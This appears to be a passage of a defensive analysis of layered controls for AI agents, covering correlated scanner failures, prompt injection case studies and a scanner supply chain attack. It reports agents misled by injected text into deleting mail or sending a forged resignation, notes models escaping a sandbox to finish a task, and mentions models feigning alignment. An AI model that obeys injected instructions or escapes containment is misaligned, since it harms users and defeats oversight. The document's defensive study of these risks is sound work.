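Eckhardt and Lee had already published an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985). Their model describes programs and inputs, but it applies equally well to layers and attacks. For a particular attack *x*, the difficulty θ(*x*) is the chance that a layer built by a given method misses it. Let *X* be the next attack, which nobody can predict. E is the average over all the attacks that might arrive, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between attacks.

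Suppose two teams build layers by the same method without influencing each other. For any given attack *x*, the two layers miss it independently, so the chance that both do is θ(*x*)². Averaging over attacks gives:

P(both miss) = E[θ(*X*)²] = (E[θ(*X*)])² + Var[θ(*X*)]

The multiplication rule gives the squared average. The true figure is the squared average plus the variance. Since a variance is never negative, the true figure is higher unless every attack is equally difficult.

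In the example at the start of this section, θ is 1 for 5% of attacks and about 0.053 for the others. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is about 0.043. The share of attacks that both layers miss is therefore about 0.01 + 0.043 = 0.053, or 5.3%, instead of 1%. A miss by one layer suggests that the attack is difficult, so the chance that the other layer also misses it rises from 10% to about 53%.

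The result is uncomfortable because it assumes so little. No layer was copied from another, and the layers are independent for each particular attack. They fail together only because some attacks are harder than others. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* makes the same argument about hardware, where some operating conditions are harder on every component.

### When a second method helps

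Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams used the same method. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If method A has the difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, then:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A(*X*)] × E[θ_B(*X*)] + Cov[θ_A(*X*), θ_B(*X*)]

Cov, the covariance, is positive if the same attacks tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if attacks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair does better than independent layers would.

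In a made-up example, half of all malicious skills hide the attack in a script and half in written instructions. Scanner A misses 2% of scripts and 18% of instructions, while scanner B misses 18% of scripts and 2% of instructions, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each type, both scanners miss 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, of malicious skills. That is about a third of the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. The covariance of their misses is −0.0064.

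Real examples of negatively correlated failures are hard to find. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They expect the correlation to be positive in most real systems, but smaller than if both teams had used the same method. A different method is therefore the better choice for a second layer if it is about as good as the original. If it is much worse, a second layer built by the original method may catch more.

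Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the formula to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer or network for signs of an attack. They point out that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. Designers can keep the detectors apart, so that one fault doesn't disable both, and require them to use different methods. Designers can also choose a detector that is strong where the other is weak, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

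To do that, a designer has to know how each detector performs on each type of attack, but most tests report only an overall rate. Rates by type also provide a guarantee. If *Q*_A,*i* and *Q*_B,*i* are the miss rates of A and B on attacks of type *i*, then:

P(both miss) ≤ sum over all types of P(type *i*) × the smaller of *Q*_A,*i* and *Q*_B,*i*

This is true however dependent the detectors are, because for any type of attack, a pair misses no more than its better detector does alone. In the made-up example, the better scanner for each type misses 2%, so the pair misses at most 2%. That limit is higher than 0.36%, but it doesn't assume that the scanners fail independently.

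### Three scanners on ClawHub

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the same 67,453 skills. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of them, static analysis 6.6% and SkillSpector 48.7%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks, so a registry that relies on a single scanner will miss whatever that scanner can't detect.

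The 81.9% is less striking than it looks, because scanners that flag few skills will rarely flag the same ones by chance. The last column of the table shows what three independent scanners with the same flagging rates would have produced.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | about 29,800 |
| Exactly one | 29,153 | about 32,900 |
| Exactly two | 5,979 | about 4,500 |
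| All three | 468 | about 170 |

The three scanners agreed more often than chance would predict. If they had flagged skills independently, about 87% of flagged skills would have had only one flag. The actual share was lower, and all three scanners flagged the same skill nearly three times as often as expected. SkillSpector accounts for 91% of the single flags, mainly because it flags nearly half of all skills.

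The flags look very different when grouped by ClawHub's final verdict.

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flags a third of the clean skills but hardly any of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues explain that it looks for excessive permissions and poorly disclosed behaviour, whereas the malicious verdicts mostly rest on harmful code in the bundled files, which VirusTotal's engines are built to find. SkillSpector's makers intend its flags as advice about what a skill could do, not as claims that the skill is malicious.

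The 206 malicious verdicts seem to let us test whether the scanners fail independently. VirusTotal missed 27.2% of them, static analysis 87.4% and SkillSpector 93.2%. If these failures were independent, we could multiply the rates and expect all three scanners to miss 22.1%, or about 46 skills. They actually missed 50, or 24.3%, so multiplying the rates appears to work quite well.

But this is weak evidence, because the verdicts came from ClawScan, a language model that had read the scanners' results. A flag from VirusTotal probably made a malicious verdict more likely, which would make VirusTotal's miss rate look lower than it is. Any malicious skill that got past all three scanners and ClawScan is also counted as clean, so it isn't among the 206. If there were 100 such skills, 49% of the malicious skills would have got past all three scanners. Some of the 206 also aren't attacks on the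 person who installs them. For example, ClawHub had blocked one because it openly helps people get around websites' defences against bots.

The near-match would mean little even if every verdict were correct. Static analysis and SkillSpector missed so many of these skills that the product of the miss rates is necessarily close to VirusTotal's own. If they had caught nothing that VirusTotal missed, the combined miss rate would have been the same as VirusTotal's, 27.2%, which is only five percentage points above the rate expected if the scanners missed skills independently. The true figure lies between the two, and with 206 skills the sampling error is about three points, so the data fit either possibility.

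Against this kind of threat, as ClawScan judged it, the two extra scanners added little. VirusTotal missed 56 of the 206 skills, and the other two together flagged only 6 of those 56.

### Disagreement and false alarms

Scanners that disagree may be catching different malicious skills, which is what a registry wants from layers, but false alarms produce the same pattern. If two scanners never catch anything malicious and each wrongly flags a random 10% of harmless skills, about 95% of the skills they flag will be flagged by only one of them. Anyone who looked only at the overlap might conclude that the two scanners complement each other.

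Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern with five scanners on skills.sh: the three the registry uses, Cisco's, and one of their own based on GPT-5.3. There were 27,111 skills that all five had analysed.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| Five | 33 |

Of the 8,402 flagged skills, 72% had only one flag, and all five scanners flagged only 33. If the scanners were independent and raised the same total number of flags, we would expect all five to flag fewer than one skill in the whole set, however the flags were divided among them. So something about those 33 skills triggered all five scanners. It could be malice or a harmless feature that looks alarming.

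To find out how many flags were false alarms, Holzbauer and colleagues checked flagged skills against the GitHub projects they came from. They randomly sampled 3,000 of the 8,153 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own had flagged, and were able to download 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and code. For example, a skill that deletes cloud servers looks alarming in isolation but makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

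If that is roughly right, two scanners agreed that thousands of skills were malicious and were nearly always wrong. Agreement between scanners is then poor evidence of malice, because both react to the same surface features, such as access to passwords or commands that delete files. For the same reason, both can also miss the same malicious skill.

The 0.52% is probably too low, though. The model read only short extracts from each project, and the 15 are cases in which the project itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an innocent-looking project wouldn't count. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker could build such a project. Two researchers also reviewed a random sample of flagged projects by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign, but with so small a sample, as many as 15% of flagged projects could still be malicious.

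### Models that make the same mistakes

Many scanners, and many of the guards that check what an agent is about to do, are now language models. Using models from different companies may not make their failures independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42% against 13%.

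Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models with the same underlying design. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even if different companies had made them. If a registry replaces the models in both its scanners with more accurate ones, each scanner may therefore miss less, but the remaining misses may overlap more.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They aren't joint miss rates, and they don't carry over directly to scanners, because two scanners that wrongly pass a malicious skill always give the same answer. But they do suggest that the models are wrong for similar reasons, which makes joint misses likely.

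Kim and colleagues also simulated something close to a stack of twenty layers. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With the models, about 20% received none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since some applicants are a poor fit for the job, but the twenty rankings clearly gave much less information than twenty independent ones would have.

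AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

The problem is likely to be worse when a guard and the agent it supervises are the same model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader marked mistakes they shared as correct. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A guard could likewise approve a bad action because it makes the same mistake as the agent.

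The one direct test does not clearly show that a shared model causes every joint failure. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested seven defences around a single language model, including text filters, a classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. An adaptive attacker tried to make the model produce harmful answers. Failures correlated at 0.30 to 0.75 in all fifteen pairs of defences that the researchers could measure, and more attacks got past the whole set than expected from multiplying the individual failure rates.

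*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, traces 71% of the association to how hard it was to get each harmful behaviour from the model with no defences. This is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The researchers had expected the shared model to be the cause, but the results could be explained without it. The way they built the test prompts and the automatic grader that scored all the answers may also have contributed to the association. Settling the question would require changing the model while keeping the defences the same.

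### Alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same problem for methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. They considered which of seven general conditions could cause each of seven techniques to fail. One condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend it shares its developers' goals. Another is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

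Three of the techniques are inexpensive to add to current training methods. Developers can train a model on human judgements of its answers, on another AI's judgements, or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai find that the same five conditions could defeat all three. Techniques that depart further from current practice share fewer weaknesses, but they are more expensive or reduce performance. A less expensive possibility is to combine debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, with direct changes to a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Each compensates for most of the other's weaknesses, but both could still fail if the model generalises badly from its training.

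These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may also fail on different occasions when it arises. Four of Knight and Leveson's programs made the same mistake in comparing angles, but failed together because of it on only eight tests. Dung and Mai's practical advice still seems sound. A fairly unreliable technique with unusual weaknesses may be more useful than a reliable one that fails whenever the existing techniques do.

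### An attacker looking for the common gap

All the formulas above average over the mix of attacks that a system will face. In security, unlike in most engineering, an attacker chooses that mix. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 attacks in a test belong to a kind that every layer misses. They would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the joint miss rate, and a small test might not include any. An attacker who finds that kind of attack can use it every time, which raises the joint miss rate to 100%.

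The extra work that several layers create for an attacker depends on what the layers share. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. Guessing a separate password for each server takes an attacker about 13 times as much work as guessing one. But if all the servers have the same software flaw, breaking into 13 takes hardly more effort than breaking into one.

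Scanners that check the same files for the same signs of malice are more like the servers with the shared flaw. An attacker who rewrites a skill until it passes one scanner may find that it passes the others too. A limit on which addresses the agent can contact would still apply, however the skill was worded.

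## The argument for layered controls in AI agents

Government agencies and AI companies argue that agents need several kinds of control. They put the argument in different ways, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Agents read and install material from strangers.
2. Current language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. Every detector misses some attacks.
4. Serious harm needs several steps, such as reaching private data and then sending it out.
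5. Controls that do not depend on the model's judgement can block some of those steps.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that some attack will eventually mislead the agent, and premises 4 and 5 imply that something can still prevent the harm. The conclusion is that the agent's owner should place controls at different steps.

### Material from strangers

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent could encounter an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts or any web page. Installed tools add to the risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that attackers publish malicious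 tools under the names of legitimate ones, and that tools can load new packages while they run.

An owner could close off much of this. The joint guidance recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and an agent that only adds up a company's own accounts reads almost nothing from strangers. The argument is much weaker for such an agent, so it would be reasonable to give it fewer controls. But many of the jobs people want agents to do, such as answering email or screening job applicants, involve reading messages from strangers, which the owner can't approve in advance.

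### Instructions and data

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the second premise in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone enters a database command into a field on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by specifying which part of a query is data, so the database never treats that part as a command.

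A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the hidden instruction as one text. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection as programmers can rule out SQL injection, and notes that OWASP, which ranks software risks, puts it first for applications built on language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, likewise concludes that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

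However, models have become much harder to mislead. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. By November, the rate was 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, even against an attacker that could adapt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against a later model, Claude Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. The tests differed, so these figures don't form a single trend, but the improvement is large.

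It still falls short of reliable separation. Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but by the rule of three, their true success rate in similar scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in November that even a 1% success rate is a "meaningful risk".

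The case for layered controls would also hold if models improved further, because it only requires that someone can sometimes mislead the agent. People can be misled too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules to follow, but also limits the refunds they can give, because some customers lie. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but an employer would probably keep the refund limit even for an unusually shrewd worker.

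Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking them. In May 2026, Anthropic described Claude models escaping from a sandbox to finish a task, which a model could do even if it ignored every malicious email.

Better models reduce the benefit of other controls. If attacks succeed a tenth as often, a control that blocks half of the successful attacks prevents a tenth as much harm. But owners may cancel out this reduction by giving better models more access. In April 2026, Anthropic expected the risks from prompt injection and misread instructions to grow as businesses trusted agents with more consequential actions.

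### Imperfect detectors

Detectors that check what an agent reads while it works have much the same problem as scanners that check skills before installation. Companies often recommend an "AI firewall", which classifies incoming text as harmless or malicious. OpenAI says these systems usually miss fully developed attacks, because the most effective ones now resemble the tricks people use on each other. The classifier then has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. In OpenAI's tests, one such attack from 2025 worked half the time.

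David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome's detector cannot flag everything that might influence the model, but still considers it valuable.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive testing defeated most of the published prompt-injection defences it examined. This strengthens the third premise, because it suggests that detectors miss some attacks and that someone who can practise against a detector will probably find one of them. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, cite a review of 78 studies, which found that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against the best defences.

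The best objection is that defenders can adapt too. An attacker will probably need several tries, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. OpenAI has trained a model to search for new attacks on Atlas, and trains the browser agent to resist the attacks that model finds. These measures should make attacks harder. But logs help only if the attacker practises where the defender can watch, and when a scanner's code is public, the attacker can practise on a private copy. OpenAI itself says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

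### The steps between an attack and the harm

OpenAI divides an attack into a source and a sink. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the agent, such as a web page the agent reads. The sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The attacker needs both, so the agent's owner can prevent the harm by controlling either.

Attacks that look like a single event often have several steps. Slides from UT Austin mention EchoLeak, a flaw that allowed one email to make Microsoft's Copilot leak files. Copilot still had to read the email, get the contents of the files and send them out. Paul and Nandy cite a study that divides prompt-injection attacks into seven stages and finds at least 21 documented attacks that passed through four or more. These cases show that long attacks are common enough to take seriously, but not that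 serious harm requires them.

Some serious harms take only one step after the agent has read the attacker's text. In one of Anthropic's tests, a malicious email led Claude to delete the user's emails. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reports that Claude did so without asking for confirmation. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asked the Atlas agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Neither attack required the agent to reach private data and then send it somewhere.

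An agent can cause harm without an outside attacker. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has permission to change files across the system. An employee asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the records that investigators would need. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes active files because their names contain the word "old".

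The fourth premise is therefore false as a general rule. A narrower version is more defensible: an attack through outside text needs both a way to influence the agent and a harmful action the agent can take. Even when the attack involves only one action, a control can apply to it. The joint guidance recommends that a person approve the deletion of critical records, and that the system hold any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it. In the first example, a mail system that kept deleted messages for 30 days would make the harm much less serious, because the messages could be recovered.

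The single-step cases still weaken the argument for having many layers. To steal a file, an attacker may have to get past limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data. But to delete a mailbox, the attacker may face only one control after misleading the agent, so the control has to be a good one. A recovery period won't help with the resignation letter if the chief executive has already read it.

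### Controls outside the model

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a "policy engine", a program outside the model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. For example, it might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. It might also require the user's approval for emails to outsiders when the agent has just read something from a suspicious source. The $500 limit would still block a $600 purchase even if an attacker had convinced the model that it was a good idea.

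Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* quotes two Google employees, Shubham Saboo and Eric Dong, who similarly want the model to do the flexible reasoning while the infrastructure around it "enforces strict limits".

A rule that blocks harm may also block useful work. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user wants and sometimes theft. A simple rule can't distinguish the two. It would also be hard to write rules for everything a general-purpose agent might do.

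Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that none combined strong protection, full usefulness and speed. Some defences that restricted the agent's actions made it up to three times as expensive to run, or refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks. Existing tests tend to miss this loss of usefulness, because the user's request usually contains everything the agent needs. In real work, a user may tell an agent to follow the instructions in a project's configuration file. A defence that makes the agent ignore all instructions in files would do very well in the usual tests but fail at this task.

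How much usefulness an agent loses depends on which ability its owner restricts. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a research agent, which doesn't need to change financial accounts, so its user loses nothing if the owner removes that ability. If an agent needs a dangerous ability, the owner can require confirmation instead of forbidding the action. Chrome's agent, for example, is designed to pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message. But each pause takes some of the user's time, and someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may not read the next one carefully. Syed and colleagues list this "approval fatigue" among the problems of relying on people to check an agent's work.

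Fixed limits can also let harmful actions through. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's experience, mentions an incident in which data left through addresses that the company had approved. Although the limit did not depend on the model's judgement, it still relied on whoever wrote the list to judge which addresses were safe. The fifth premise seems secure despite this, because it only requires that such controls block some steps. Designs that keep untrusted text from steering an agent's actions aim to block more.

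### How much to rely on detection

Everyone quoted here recommends more than one kind of control, but they disagree about how much to expect from detection. David C expects the least, and advises concentrating more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious text out. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking which parts of a prompt are data makes attacks harder, but treats this as lowering the odds that an attack succeeds. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that a task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

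The joint guidance, which the NCSC also helped to write, has no such ranking. It recommends filters for prompt injection, detectors for unusual behaviour, a second agent that checks tasks against policy, minimal permissions and human approval. But it says that controls on inputs only partially mitigate the common risks. Its simplest protection is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

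Google gives detection a larger role. Díaz and colleagues make the policy engine the first layer, because defences that use a model's judgement can't provide guarantees. Those defences, which include models trained to recognise attacks, form the second layer, because they can account for context that fixed rules miss. Díaz and colleagues consider neither layer sufficient alone.

OpenAI relies heavily on safety training, which it says causes the agent to refuse most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of. For the rest, a mechanism called Safe Url tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party, and then either asks the user or blocks the transfer. Safe Url still depends on detection, but recognising that private information is leaving may be easier than recognising a malicious message, which is what a firewall has to do.

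Anthropic emphasises different controls for different products. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes the product's improved safeguards to extra classifiers and better training of both the model and the probes that help detect attacks. A May 2026 account of containment by Anthropic's engineers starts with the environment the agent runs in, and ZenML's summary of that work stresses isolation and fixed boundaries.

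Much of this disagreement probably comes from what the products are meant to do. People use a browser agent because it can visit almost any site and act as they would, so its maker can't restrict it very much. A company that sells agents also has a commercial reason to prefer defences that leave their abilities intact, while a government adviser loses nothing by recommending that people do without those abilities. Either side may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to look at test results before accepting either emphasis.

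### More steps or more scanners

The argument supports adding a control at a step that doesn't have one. Suppose an agent answers email, and a detector already checks each incoming message. The five premises don't imply that a second detector there would catch much that the first misses, and scanners often miss the same attacks. But a limit on where the agent can send data could stop a theft that both detectors missed.

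*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and presents a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is close to true by definition, since no control can detect something that never reaches it, but it is a useful reminder that even a perfect check on incoming email would not reveal a malicious tool. Many real attacks cross several layers, which gives the defender more than one place to stop them.

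Some experimental evidence also favours putting controls in different places. Paul and Nandy added four such controls to a system of six cooperating agents and reported that the success rate of attacks fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, though their results for each category of attack imply an average nearer 3.2%. They used a fixed set of attacks and acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better.

The official advice doesn't always make the distinction clear. The joint guidance tells developers to use "multiple, overlapping layers of security controls". Three similar scanners might satisfy that description, and they might also satisfy NIST's definition of defence in depth. The guidance's next recommendation, to put controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, is more helpful. The guidance also suggests using redundant agents to check each other's outputs, but the argument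 for layered controls gives this little support unless the agents make different mistakes.

An owner who can add one more control could start with David C's estimate of the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The owner could then trace the steps from the material the agent reads to that outcome and look for one that has no control. If the agent can empty a mailbox, that step may well be the deletion, and a recovery period for deleted mail would probably do more good than a third scanner for incoming mail.

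## What each layer stops and what it lets through

Suppose a user installs the spreadsheet skill whose last written step is to upload the user's file to a stranger's server. The scan had no findings, the summaries are good, and the next file the user opens lists a small company's staff with their salaries and bank details. Several other controls could still block the upload or limit the harm, but each adds work or makes the agent less convenient to use.

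*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a four-layer design for protecting nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak of patient records could break American privacy law. The layers are a sandbox, a separate program that holds the agents' access keys, a limit on outgoing connections, and labels and rules that tell the model which text to trust. In March 2026 the company was still moving its agents to the full design, and Maiti reports no test in which attackers tried to get past all four layers. The paper is therefore better evidence of how people build such layers than of how well they work.

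### Choosing and pinning sources

An owner can restrict an agent to skills from known authors, or to a list that someone in the company has approved. If the stranger's skill isn't on the list, the user never installs it and the upload never happens. But most of the registry becomes unavailable, and someone has to review every request. A person with no security team can rarely do this well, and may treat a skill's popularity as a sign that it is safe.

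Pinning means recording the hash of one exact version so that the installation tool refuses any other. It wouldn't stop the upload, because the harmful sentence was already in the version the user chose. It would stop an author who publishes a harmless skill, waits for people to install it and then adds the upload in an update. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until someone approves a newer version.

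Neither measure helps if a trusted author's current release is malicious. This can happen without the author intending it, as it did to the makers of a security scanner in 2026.

### The scan and the Trivy compromise

In the example, the scan has already failed. This isn't unusual, since even the best scanner in Yang and colleagues' main test missed 7% of malicious skills. A scanner can also create a new risk, because it is another program and people often run it where it can reach passwords and keys.

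Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner, and many organisations run it automatically whenever they build software. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers got into the project's release process in late February. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced the project's credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and replaced nearly every version of a component that runs it in automated builds. The malicious code stole passwords and keys while the scan ran as usual and produced the expected output. A "no findings" result from such a run could still have been correct about the software it scanned.

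The maintainers' advisory on GitHub, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), reports that the malicious scanner was available for about 3 hours and the component for about 12. Two more malicious versions followed on 22 March and stayed up for about 10 hours. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites the security company Mandiant's count of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments across the attackers' wider campaign. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used Trivy to get into the cloud account behind the European Commission's public websites. The Commission had received the malicious version through normal software updates.

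Most people who had pinned a safe version were unaffected. The exceptions had pinned the build component to a version from before 9 April 2025. That version was harmless, but it fetched a second component without pinning it, and the second component was malicious for about four hours.

The Commission was following the standard advice to keep software up to date, which CERT-EU still gives alongside its recommendation to pin. Aqua's commercial product shows one way to reconcile the two. Its copy of Trivy lags behind the open-source releases and each update goes through a review, so it never included the malicious version. Waiting a day before each update would have outlasted all of these exposure periods, but waiting also prolongs exposure to any flaw that the update fixes.

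The clean-up affected people whom the attack may never have reached. Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* explains that only a few of the foundation's projects used the component. The foundation still temporarily disabled every outside build component it had allowed on the basis of a verified creator, and warned projects that their builds might fail.

This is a good reason to give scanners very little access, but not to stop scanning. A program that checks a skill's folder has to read the folder and perhaps download new rules, but it doesn't need the user's passwords.

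An auditing tool that also repairs what it finds is harder to restrict. At Maiti's company, one AI agent logs in to all nine machines to look for exposed keys and unsafe settings. Its first audit found four high-severity problems, which the company fixed the same day. Maiti calls this agent the most valuable target in the fleet, because anyone who took it over could reach every other agent. The company limits the agent's account and keeps logs that the agent can't alter. Maiti suggests separating scanning from repair, or using a scanner that isn't an agent. The second suggestion looks sensible, since the four problems were exposed keys and files with the wrong permissions, which an ordinary program could find without being open to prompt injection.

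### The model's own resistance

When the agent reaches the skill's last step, the model may notice that summarising a spreadsheet doesn't require sending it anywhere, and skip the step or ask the user. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, and this protection places almost no burden on the user.

Published success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by Gray Swan in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would have succeeded within 100. The observed 63% suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time but gave way to others fairly easily.

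How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

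Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports attack success rates of 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 on another Gray Swan test, which allowed 15 attempts.

These rates may be too optimistic for the spreadsheet skill. Prompt-injection tests mostly hide the attack in something the agent reads during a task, such as a web page. Here the attack is in a skill that the user chose to install, and an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Maiti cites a 2025 study by Schmotz and colleagues, which showed that very simple prompt injections in skill files can lead an agent to leak data. Current models may resist such instructions better, but the published rates don't measure this.

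Maiti's fourth layer is meant to help the model decide what to trust. The software around the agent attaches the sender's identity to each incoming message, so nobody can impersonate the owner just by changing a display name. It also labels quoted messages and tool output as untrusted. The agent's instructions include five rules, such as not treating quoted text as a command and asking the user when in doubt. Maiti doesn't list installed skills as untrusted text, so the upload step might not be labelled.

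Maiti calls this layer the "most brittle" of the four because it works only if the model follows the instructions about what to trust. A sandbox or a network rule still applies when an attacker's text has misled the model. Some designs avoid the weakness by keeping untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan.

Even so, the company depends on this layer for some threats. Maiti compared the design with eleven case studies from an earlier experiment on OpenClaw agents and listed at least one relevant layer for nine of them. Six of those nine have only one layer listed, and for three of the six it is this brittle one. If an attacker corrupted an agent in one of these three ways, the other layers would limit the damage, but nothing else would prevent the corruption.

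### Permissions

Limits on which files and accounts the agent can use wouldn't prevent the upload, because the agent has to read a file to summarise it. They would only keep the skill from taking the user's other files.

A stolen access key lets an attacker use an account from anywhere. Maiti's company found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file, and also found credential files that any program on the machine could read. In the new design, a separate program keeps the keys. An agent sends its requests for outside services to this program, which adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent never sees the key, but can still send requests through the program while they control the agent. The program limits the number, size and destination of those requests.

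The main drawback of permissions is the work of keeping them narrow. Each new task may need another folder or another account, and people get tired of adding them one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

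### Isolation in a sandbox

Maiti's design uses a sandbox called gVisor, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system and controls what the program can reach.

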